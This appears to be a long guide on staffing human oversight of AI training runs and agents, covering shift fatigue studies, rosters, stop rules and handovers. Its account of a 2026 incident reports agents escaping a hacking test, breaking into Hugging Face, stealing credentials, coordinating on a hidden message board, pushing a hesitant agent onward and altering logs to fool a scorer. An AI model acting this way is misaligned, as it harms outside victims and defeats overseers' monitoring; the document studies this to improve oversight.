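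In 2003 Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled injury and accident records from workplaces with three shifts. The risk was about 18% higher on afternoon shifts and 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Over successive night shifts, the risk was about 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth.

A later meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, which Folkard co-wrote, gave almost the same figures. *How to schedule night shift work* (Garde, Begtrup and colleagues, 2020) reproduces them with margins of error. The increase on the fourth night was 36%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 62%. The increases on the second and third nights could be due to chance.

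Large hospital studies have not found the same pattern. In Danish records, employees who worked four nights in a week had the same injury risk as those who worked none. In *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, Mikko Härmä and colleagues compared each injured Finnish hospital employee's shifts around the injury with the same person's shifts at another time, so lasting differences between people can't explain the results. Night shifts carried no extra risk (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference), but the odds of injury were 33% higher on a shift that followed a night shift.

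Hospital staff may do less lifting and moving at night, which would hide the effect of fatigue. None of these studies measured missed alarms, which matter most on an AI watch but would not appear in injury counts, because a drowsy engineer who misses an alarm does not get hurt. Air traffic control is a closer comparison. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022) describes a small study in which 13 controllers felt most tired on the night shift, although they had fewer aircraft to handle. Engineers may therefore be tired even when the night is quiet.

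Shift length shows a more consistent effect, but its size varies a great deal.

| Evidence on 12-hour shifts | Increase in risk |
|---|---|
| Folkard and Tucker's pooled accident records, compared with 8 hours | About 27% |
| Fischer and colleagues' meta-analysis of injuries, compared with 8 hours | 77% |
| A review cited by Terenzi and colleagues, compared with 8 hours | About 100% |
| Finnish hospital employees, shifts of 12 hours or more | 23% higher odds |

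Fischer and colleagues also found a 54% increase for 10-hour shifts. But when researchers tested 52 experienced air traffic controllers, those on 10-hour shifts did as well as those on 8-hour shifts during the first four days of the rotation. Performance dropped most clearly on the night shift that ended the 8-hour schedule.

Many employees like 12-hour shifts because they get more days off, and these shifts need half as many handovers as 6-hour shifts. A physically active nurse may cope better with the last four hours of a 12-hour shift than someone watching a screen. On this evidence, an eight-hour shift seems safer for a night watch.

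Part of the problem is lost sleep. *Working hours and health* cites home recordings in which workers slept about 5.5 hours around night and early-morning shifts, over two hours less than around day or afternoon shifts. Some air traffic controllers worked two afternoons, two mornings and a night in one week, finishing a morning shift and returning the same night. They slept 3.75 hours before the night shift in one study and 2.4 hours in another.

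The gap between shifts therefore matters. Danish hospital employees with 9 to 11 hours between shifts had 32% more injuries than those with 15 to 17. In a survey, nurses who had such short gaps less often than before also had much lower odds of reporting that they had harmed a patient. The Finnish study found no clear effect of short gaps.

Garde and colleagues recommend at most three night shifts in a row, with shifts of no more than nine hours and at least 11 hours between them, though they describe the evidence as limited. They also advise pregnant women to work at most one night a week, because of a higher risk of miscarriage. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies night work as probably carcinogenic, so an organisation has reason to avoid unnecessary night shifts even if its staff perform well on them.

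### Long hours awake and sudden waking

On-call engineers often work at night after a full day in the office. In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested the hand-eye coordination of 40 people at intervals while they stayed awake for 28 hours, and on another occasion while they drank alcohol every half hour. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After 24 hours, they performed about as badly as they did at 0.10%.

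The experiment had people follow a moving target, which is different from reading a log. Participants had also been awake longest at night, so the experiment can't separate lack of sleep from the effect of the body clock. On-call engineers face both, however, and Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer found comparable effects in 2000 with a wider range of tests. Someone who gets up at seven has been awake for 17 hours by midnight. Asking that person to stay until morning would be a bad way to cover for a sick colleague.

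An engineer woken from sleep has to contend with sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and is strongest in the first few minutes. In 1999 Dorothy Bruck and Danielle Pisani woke 12 people with a fire alarm and had them direct firefighting in a computer simulation. In the first three minutes, their scores were as low as 51% of normal. After half an hour, they could still be 20% below normal. Waking from deep sleep lowered scores further during the first nine minutes.

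Adam Wertz and colleagues reported in 2006 that people did worse at mental arithmetic just after waking from a full night's sleep than after staying awake for 26 hours. Most of the impairment was gone within ten minutes, but slight effects lasted up to two hours. Both studies were small, but in both, performance was worst in the first minutes after waking.

A five-minute response time therefore requires an engineer to start work just after waking, when they are least alert. For an alarm with a 15-minute response time, like the one for an unauthorised password described earlier, software should already have paused the agent, so the engineer can spend the first few minutes waking up and reading.

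Being on call can disrupt sleep even when little happens. Lars Torsvall and Torbjörn Åkerstedt recorded the sleep of ships' engineers in the 1980s and found that they slept worse on nights when they were on call, even before the first alarm. Giving each person fewer nights on call would help, but reducing false alarms would not fully solve the problem.

### Limits on watches in other jobs

Some employers limit how long people may watch without a break. Baggage screeners at European airports generally look at X-ray images for no more than about 20 minutes before switching to another task. Britain has long limited air traffic controllers to two hours at a control position before a break of at least 30 minutes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also aims to give its controllers a break within two hours. In 2024, after a panel of fatigue scientists reviewed its schedules, the agency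 announced longer rest periods between shifts.

| Rule | Who follows it | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes at the screen | European baggage screeners | Fairly well. It matches the laboratory results on attention, but at one airport detection depended on how fast the bags arrived as well as on time at the screen. |
| A break within two hours | British and US controllers | Weakly. Studies of supervisory work found performance falling after anything from 20 minutes to two hours. |
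| At most 10 hours on duty | British and US controllers | Partly. Controllers did equally well on 8 and 10 hours by day, but injury data favour shorter shifts. |
| At most two nights in a row | British controllers | Cautious. The clearest rise in injuries comes on the fourth night. |
| 10 hours between shifts, 12 before a midnight shift | US controllers | Well supported in principle, though Garde and colleagues recommend at least 11 hours before any shift. |

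These rules depend on national law and culture as well as science, so schedules differ between countries. Terenzi and colleagues describe a comparison of 13 air traffic organisations, some of which used four days on and two off, while others used five and two, six and three, or no fixed cycle. Terenzi and colleagues conclude that no single length or frequency of break can suit every control centre, because traffic and airspace vary so much.

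On an AI watch, the 20-minute limit can apply to someone who stares at live charts. Someone who mainly answers alarms has more varied work and can probably follow the two-hour rule. In either case, a break requires another person to take over or a way to make the system safe while nobody is watching.

### A roster for one training run and 300 agents

Suppose a laboratory with a single office has one large training run and 300 agents. Software replaces broken processors and restarts the run. Irreversible actions wait until working hours for approval. At night the monitors raise two alarms an hour, each taking ten minutes to check, so one watcher is busy about a third of the time.

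The laboratory wants someone awake at all times because some of its agents work on live systems and cannot all stop for the night. One watcher works each eight-hour shift, with shifts starting at 07:00, 15:00 and 23:00. Six watchers follow the same 12-day pattern, each starting it two days after the previous watcher.

| Days | Shift |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Morning, 07:00–15:00 |
| 3 and 4 | Afternoon, 15:00–23:00 |
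| 5 and 6 | Night, 23:00–07:00 |
| 7 to 12 | No watch |

Every shift has one watcher. Nobody works more than two nights in a row, and the shortest gap between shifts is 16 hours. Watchers have 24 hours between their last afternoon shift and their first night shift, enough to sleep late and nap. Each person averages 28 hours of watching a week under this pattern, but works an average of 33 hours a week over a year. The difference gives the team 30 hours a week for handovers and practice. Watchers also use some of days 7 to 12 to cover for absent colleagues.

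Outside office hours, two engineers are on call from home, one for the training run and one for the agents, and they back each other up. They have 30 minutes to respond, because the watcher can pause an agent or the run in the meantime. Nine engineers share this duty, following Google's minimum for a single office. Anyone who works during the night starts late the next day. The laboratory needs 15 people in total, six whose main job is the watch and nine who mostly do other work.

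| Hours | Who is available | Strength of cover | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 07:00–19:00 | Watcher and most engineers | Strongest | Planned restarts and new permissions happen only now |
| Weekdays, 19:00–23:00 | Watcher, with on-call engineers awake at home | Good | No planned changes |
| Weekends, 07:00–23:00 | Watcher, with on-call engineers possibly out | Fair | No planned changes, and approvals wait until Monday |
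| Every night, 23:00–03:00 | Watcher, with on-call engineers asleep or tired | Weak | Agents lose any live access they don't need |
| Every night, 03:00–07:00 | The same watcher, now at the sleepiest time, with on-call engineers asleep | Weakest | As above, and the watcher pauses any agent whose behaviour is unclear |

The first of the two nights is likely to be harder, since studies consistently find that people are sleepiest on their first night shift. Folkard and Tucker found that injury risk peaked early in the night shift, rather than when people are sleepiest, and then fell, with only a small rise between 03:00 and 04:00. This may be because people do less risky work late in the night. Agents keep the same pace until morning, so it seems safer to plan around sleepiness than injury risk.

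The night watcher works alone and has nobody to take over during breaks, which is the weakest point of this roster. The laboratory could have software pause every agent with live access for half an hour at 01:00, 03:00 and 05:00, so those agents would lose an hour and a half of work a night. If they can't stop for that long, a second night watcher would add 56 hours a week, or 1.7 people, and the team would grow from six to eight.

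A laboratory that can remove all its agents' live access every evening, as suggested earlier, could rely on the nine on-call engineers without the watch. This is much cheaper and spares everyone regular night work, so it is worth trying first.

Nobody has tested a roster like this on people who watch AI agents. The laboratory could insert one planted test between 03:00 and 07:00 every night and another every afternoon. After three months, it would have about 90 results for each period, enough to detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% in the afternoon to 60% at night, but not a drop to 75%.

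## Responding to an alarm and deciding whether to stop a run

Whoever answers an alarm at night has to make decisions with little information, often while the agent or training run is still going. These decisions are easier if the organisation has settled in advance what to do first and who may stop which runs and agents.

### The five steps of a response

1. Acknowledge the alarm. The watcher or on-call engineer presses a button to show colleagues that someone is dealing with it. If nobody does so within five minutes, software pages the backup.
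2. Check whether the alarm is real. The responder reads the commands or charts that set it off and compares them with what the agent or run was supposed to do. This step needs a time limit, because an unsure person can always find another log to read.
3. Limit the damage. The responder takes the smallest step that prevents further harm, such as withdrawing a password, cutting off internet access or pausing one agent. They should save the logs before cleaning anything up, since deleting an agent's files may also delete the evidence of what it did.
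4. Escalate. The responder calls someone with more authority or knowledge if the cause is unclear, if the problem affects another team or company, or if the first measures have not worked.
5. Stop or continue. Somebody with the authority to decide does so, and writes down the reason and a time to look at the decision again.

When harm can occur within seconds of an alarm, software has to limit the damage first. The engineer, who may still be groggy and has not been following the run, checks what happened afterwards.

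A responder checking an alarm can easily confirm what happened without checking whether it was allowed. For example, when a monitor correctly detects that an agent has scanned the company's network, the responder might confirm the scan, identify the agent and close the alarm without finding out whether the agent had permission.

### Stop rules and the authority to stop

A stop rule is a condition, written down in advance, under which staff or software must pause a run or an agent. The main reason to write one is that a responder deciding alone at night will be tempted to let the run or agent continue. The drawbacks of stopping are visible at once, as processors sit idle, a deadline slips and colleagues ask why. If the pause prevents harm, nobody sees that harm, so the pause can look like a waste of money.

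The same reluctance has contributed to industrial disasters. In 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that two connected platforms kept producing oil while Piper burned, because their managers were reluctant to shut down. At Milford Haven, staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have stopped it.

The rules below are invented examples for a company that runs agents.

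| Condition | What stops | Before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches a system outside its permissions | That agent, immediately | Someone finds out how it got there and closes the route |
| A second agent does the same within a day | Every agent on that task, immediately | Someone also checks whether the agents are sharing information |
| Responders can't explain a serious alarm within 30 minutes | The task or run that set it off | The on-call engineer and a manager from another team agree |
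| An agent keeps working on a task that no model has ever solved | That agent, at a fixed spending limit | Nothing, because the task counts as unsolved |

Anyone on watch should be able to pause a run without asking permission. Restarting should take two people, at least one of whom is not responsible for the run's deadline. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a mistaken pause usually does limited harm, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm. Managers also have to accept needless pauses without blaming anyone, or staff will stop using their authority to pause runs.

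### What a six-hour pause costs

Suppose a monitor finds weak signs that agents in a reinforcement learning run have reached the internet, and finding out for certain will take six hours. The run uses 10,000 processors at two dollars an hour each, so pausing it for six hours costs $120,000. If the alarm is real and the run continues, the company expects $5 million of damage to itself and others. Pausing would prevent 80% of that, because some of the damage has already happened. With p as the chance that the alarm is real, the expected costs are

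continuing = p × $5,000,000

pausing = $120,000 + p × $1,000,000

| Chance that the alarm is real | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| 3% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 5% | $250,000 | $170,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $320,000 |

Pausing is the cheaper choice whenever the chance is above 3%, so an alarm that is probably false can still justify a pause.

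The benefit of pausing is hard to see from inside the company. If 20 such alarms go off in a year and each has a 5% chance of being real, the pauses cost $2.4 million and prevent $4 million of damage on average. But there is a 36% chance that all 20 will be false. After such a year, a manager would see $2.4 million spent without preventing any damage, even though the rule was right.

Pausing a run costs much less if someone checks the alarm early in the pause. Suppose the company pauses the run for 30 minutes, and a check in that time rules out 80% of false alarms without dismissing any real ones. If the alarm has a 5% chance of being real and the run stays paused only when doubt remains, the average cost of idle processors falls from $120,000 to about $36,000. Pausing is then worth the cost even if fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The saving depends on a reliable check, and a tired responder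 may dismiss a real alarm.

The result also depends on the other numbers. If a six-hour delay also cost $1 million in lost sales, pausing would pay off only above 28%. If the possible damage were $50 million and the delay cost nothing extra, pausing would pay off above 0.3%. Nobody can estimate such damage precisely, and a company may leave out harm to outsiders that it might never have to pay for.

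Some doubtful alarms do not justify a pause. If the only risk from a slowly rising loss is wasted training, continuing for six more hours wastes at most $120,000, which is what pausing for that long would cost. The engineer can let the run continue while investigating and go back to an earlier checkpoint if necessary.

Pausing an evaluation, which tests a model without training it, often costs much less than pausing a large training run. A six-hour pause on 500 processors would cost $6,000. If the possible damage were the same $5 million, the pause would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 600 were real.

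### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. Its staff had several chances to act before the break-in. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

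| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around Tuesday 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| Saturday 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test and to the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
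| Saturday 4 and Sunday 5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out an internal service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| Tuesday 7 July | The rebuilt service was running again | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into Hugging Face, which was at its peak | Nothing |
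| Friday 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| Sunday 19 July | At 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| Monday 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

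By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack.

On 27 June the responders correctly worked out what was happening but let it continue, perhaps because strange network activity during a hacking test looked like a model doing its assigned task. OpenAI's later investigation found a more serious problem that they seem to have missed: agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the day before the alert. Responders found evidence of this only after the outage.

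The repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the routes that OpenAI knew about, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. But the agents had been looking for ways out for weeks, and the repairs did not stop them from looking. They were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. If OpenAI had required an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a repaired service before restarting, someone might have connected the outage with what colleagues had seen in May.

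All the alerts in the table fell on weekends, and so did most of the intrusion's peak, which lasted from Friday evening until early Monday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI blames gaps in monitoring and escalation, though the timing could also suggest thin staffing. ITPro quotes an outside commentator who says an agent "ran unchecked for a full weekend", but this describes the timing, not how many people were on duty.

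Some evidence also counts against a simple staffing explanation. On-call staff investigated on Saturday 27 June, and responders took the damaged service offline on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. The first sighting in May and the decision to resume testing both fell on Tuesdays. The slowest response was on 19 July, when the alert went off just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco and nobody began stopping the tests for five and a half hours. That delay could have been caused by too few people on duty or by a difficult investigation.

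### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists weak escalation as one of the causes of the incident, along with the models' behaviour and missing safeguards. This summary says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's technical report says they "could have".

The missing safeguards included monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It says the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the comparison benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. A page would not have guaranteed a pause either, since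 the people who received the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

A stop rule could have covered part of the models' behaviour. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in came from those 198. The agents that drove the incident had also used unusually large amounts of computing. A limit on computing for unsolved tasks would have ended many of these attempts without anyone recognising an attack, although it might also have prevented a model from solving a task for the first time.

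Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to review the agents' behaviour. The two groups identified 1,200 agents that had sent about 70,000 messages on the board, 700 of which took part in the attack. But the review covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so it did not assess the decision of 27 June or the response on 19 July, which matter most to anyone designing an on-call system. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of these failures.

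Critics have also asked why OpenAI said so little about related incidents. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. The news site OODA Loop also summarises a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to a hacking incident of this kind.

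The emailed warnings matter because they described the monitoring gap that OpenAI later acknowledged. However, large companies receive many warnings, and the ones that come true get the most attention. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, concludes that OpenAI should replace its management. A narrower lesson is that the executives were weighing a known release date against harm that had not happened yet. A rule that no test may run without monitoring would have settled the question before the deadline came up.

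OpenAI can stop a model when it notices a problem in time. When the long-running model mentioned earlier worked around its restrictions, OpenAI paused access to it until the company had written new tests and improved the safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

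Under the old arrangement, responders apparently needed a reason to stop a run, but now doubt is enough. An engineer who pauses a run at night is therefore following a rule and doesn't have to defend a personal judgement.

The new rule might have made a large difference on 19 July. If OpenAI had treated the alert as one of the most serious and paged someone at once, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33 UTC, five hours earlier than they did. Stopping then could have prevented the agents from using stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43.

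It is less clear what the rule would have changed on 27 June. The responders had found real unauthorised activity, so the alert was not false and a strict reading would have required a pause. But someone who considered the activity a normal part of a hacking test might still have called it a false alarm. The rule would be stronger if it listed activities that always require a pause, such as communication between agents that are supposed to work separately. OpenAI says it is developing triggers of this kind, graded by severity, and will define more clearly which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

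Besides extending its monitoring, OpenAI is building software that can find and stop every test of a given type across the company. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI accepted this delay to avoid a harm that may never happen, but only after an incident had shown what that harm could look like.

### Automatic pausing or human judgement

OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severely misbehaving systems without waiting for a person. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. The speed of the July attack is a strong argument for both. According to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

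According to the technical report's timeline, agents uploaded a harmful file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers returned confidential settings, and by 05:04 working passwords were on the agents' message board. An engineer who was paged at the moment of the upload and took the full 30 minutes to investigate would have paused the agents at 05:05, one minute too late to keep those passwords from spreading.

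The agents also made decisions faster than people could review them. One agent stopped because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. A person who needs 15 minutes to understand an alarm can't take part in such an exchange.

But the whole attack took much longer than any single step. The agents had been back on the internet for three days before the upload, and they kept expanding their access for two days after it. An engineer who paused them an hour late would still have prevented most of the damage. Software therefore has to block dangerous single actions, but a person can be fast enough to recognise and end a campaign that lasts for days.

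The most obvious problem with automatic pausing is false alarms. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 100 in a night. If each one paused a single agent for half an hour, the company would lose 50 hours of agents' work, which is tolerable across 10,000 sessions, but if each paused the whole training run for that long, the run might make no progress all night. Automatic pauses should therefore affect as little as possible, and software should stop a whole run only under a few clear and serious conditions.

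A pause can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. For such jobs, software can let the agent finish the current step before it stops, or undo the unfinished work. Neither is suitable for an agent that is copying private data, because the harm grows the longer it runs.

Software can act only on conditions that someone has thought to define. On 27 June, a person who knew about the message board could in principle have seen that agents were cooperating when they were supposed to work separately, even if no rule covered it. This is the best argument for human judgement, although in this case people had the information and misjudged it.

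Agents may also interfere with the software meant to stop them. METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a lot of work into altering the logs of their actions, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer. On 19 July, the agents read passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The controls that pause agents, and the logs those controls depend on, should be kept on separate systems that no agent can reach.

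Software can reasonably pause a small part of the work immediately and leave a person to decide whether to widen the pause or end it. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the software pauses everything that shares passwords or a network with the suspect agent. The work stays paused until someone approves a restart, because a pause that ended by itself would restart the agents whenever the engineer slept through the page. At worst, the company then loses a night's work on one task to a false alarm, though the loss may be greater if customers depend on the agents.

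Companies should practise shutdowns, because they can take longer than people expect. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. Six days later they found another version of the model still in use. In a drill, a company could plant a fake alarm and measure how long it takes to stop every copy of the agent, not just the one that set off the alarm.

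## Handing over between shifts and teams

A watcher who pauses a run at 22:00 may go home at 23:00 before anyone knows what went wrong. Whoever takes over depends on the handover, the transfer of information and responsibility from one shift or team to another. With three shifts a day, there are 21 handovers a week.

### What the next person needs to know

An incoming watcher needs to know the current state of the runs and agents, what is abnormal, what colleagues have already tried and what they expect to happen next. The watcher also needs to know which alarms are silenced and who now has the authority to pause or restart. Charts show most of the current state but little of the rest. A silenced alarm is especially easy to overlook because the screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong.

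HSE's *Shift handover* divides the process into three stages. The outgoing person prepares, the two people talk, and the incoming person checks the information while taking over. HSE recommends a face-to-face conversation as well as written notes, with both people responsible for making sure the information is understood.

### Piper Alpha and the missing valve

The simplest handover failure is that somebody leaves something out. On the day of the Piper Alpha fire in 1988, maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid, and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. The pump was also due for an overhaul, which had not started. Each job had its own permit, a form that authorises work on equipment. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, the fitter could not get the lifting equipment to put the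 valve back, so he suspended the permit for that job until the next day.

CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from an American centre for chemical safety, recounts that the crews discussed the pump but not the valve at the shift change. The control-room and maintenance logs had no entry about the valve. About three and a half hours after the fitter stopped work, the other pump failed, and the whole platform risked shutting down. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* says the night crew found the permit for the overhaul, still unused, and started the first pump.

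Little physical evidence survived, but Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that a leak through the badly secured plate most likely caused the first explosion. As little as 30 kg of condensate may have escaped, in about thirty seconds.

The night crew looked for a permit before they acted, and the one they found seemed to answer their question, so they had no obvious reason to look for another. An engineer could make the same mistake with a training run by reading that a hardware repair is finished and missing a separate note that the run's monitor is off. The safest place for such a warning is the restart button, which could list every unfinished job on that run.

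HSE treats the failed handover as one of many factors in the disaster. It also notes that most accidents caused by poor communication between shifts involved planned maintenance. It recommends finishing such work within one shift where possible, and the same advice would suit planned changes to a training run.

According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen also criticised the platform's managers for assuming that the permit system worked because nobody had told them of any problems. Some workers knew that handovers and log entries were often inadequate. Managers can learn how good their handovers are by sitting in on a few.

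### Texas City and the one-line log entry

People can also receive information at a handover and misunderstand it. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a poor shift change a few hours earlier.

During the night, an operator had started filling a 52-metre tower with raffinate, a flammable liquid used in petrol. He worked from a small control room near the tower, did not record which start-up steps he had completed, and left about an hour early. The entry in the main control room's logbook read "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit's name, and "pack" was refinery jargon for "fill".

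The day operator thought this meant that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. The colleague who briefed him had not done the filling and could tell him little more. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and did not speak to anyone from the night shift. Shift directors had agreed not to start the unit because they believed the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the unit's operators. After a confused exchange about where to send the products, the day operator closed the valve that let liquid out of the tower. He then added more liquid for over three hours, until the tower overflowed.

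A better log entry might not have prevented the explosion. The day operator could see that the tower's gauge read 97%, and operators there routinely filled it well above the 50% the procedure specified. The gauge was faulty and later showed the level falling while it was rising. An independent alarm had failed to sound during the night, but nobody noticed, so the night shift could not have mentioned it at the handover. Even so, a completed checklist would have told the day operator how far the start-up had got.

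Watchers can avoid some misunderstandings by writing handover notes for someone who has never seen the problem. A note like "Loss a bit high, restarted" leaves out how high the loss was, how long it had been high, and which checkpoint the run restarted from.

### Inherited judgements and problems without an owner

An early guess can become an accepted fact as it passes from shift to shift. Suppose an afternoon watcher sees an agent scanning the network and writes "probably part of the hacking test". The night watcher copies this into the next note without the word "probably". By morning everyone treats the scan as harmless, although nobody has checked. A note should separate what someone saw from what they think caused it, and name the person who made the guess.

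A new person can also correct the previous shift's mistakes. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) cites research showing that a fresh perspective helps people notice when colleagues have fixated on a wrong explanation. During 16 handovers at NASA, only eight of the 75 questions staff asked were meant to uncover errors. One of these was "Do you know that for sure?"

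Sometimes several people know about a problem and none of them is responsible for it. *Tool*, a guide from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, says confusion about who is responsible, or exactly when responsibility passes, has been a major contributor to medical errors. Between teams, the information may not arrive at all. For example, news of the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May had not reached the leaders who handled July's outage. Someone who posts about a problem in another team's channel should remain responsible for it until a named person accepts it.

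Weekends add to the risk because a problem that appears on Friday afternoon passes through eight handovers by Monday at 07:00. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing the problem, the chance that it never reaches Monday's team is about one in three. An organisation can avoid most of these losses by keeping open problems on a single list, each with an owner, until somebody closes them. Then nobody has to copy them from note to note.

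### What I-PASS achieved in hospitals

Human Factors 101 reports that several studies have found more accidents around shift changes, especially at the start of a shift. But neither these studies nor the inquiries show how much harm better handovers would prevent.

The best evidence on that comes from children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a structured handover there and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). The method is known as I-PASS, after the five parts of each handover from one junior doctor to the next:

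- Illness severity: how ill the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened so far and the current plan.
- Action list: what still needs doing.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points.

Doctors had to give every handover both aloud and in writing. They attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The programme also included a computer course and a poster campaign.

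Each hospital recorded errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals started in three waves. The study covered 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before the change and 5,224 after it. Nurses searched records and staff reports for possible errors, and two doctors classified them without knowing which period they came from.

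| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Cases of preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Cases of unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | Could be due to chance |
| Minutes of conversation per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 | Could be due to chance |

The doctors did not spend significantly less time with patients or more time at the computer, although these figures leave out the training.

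No group of hospitals kept its old handovers for comparison, so other improvements during the same period could explain part of the drop. The nurses also knew whether I-PASS had started, which might have influenced what they recorded. But the hospitals started at different times, so a single outside event is a less likely explanation. The steady rate of unpreventable harm also suggests that the later patients weren't just healthier.

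Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all of them. At one hospital the error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17%. Medication errors, almost half of the total, did not change significantly. The study didn't test the five-part format separately from the training and feedback, so an organisation that copies only the format may not get the same benefit.

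Later studies give clearer evidence that I-PASS improves handovers than that it prevents harm. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handovers were still better on eight of nine measures after 18 months. Rates of readmission and several complications did not change significantly, but these have many other causes, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, also found more complete handovers. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites studies that report lasting safety improvements in a range of settings, but treats the long-term use of I-PASS by more experienced doctors as an open question.

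At 2.5 minutes per agent, discussing 300 agents would take 12.5 hours. A half-hour overlap between shifts allows time for about 12 items, so the handover conversation should cover only abnormal behavior, unfinished work and silenced alerts.

### What other control rooms do

Patterson and colleagues compared handovers in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 handover strategies in records of more than 400 hours of observation and found 19 in at least one setting.

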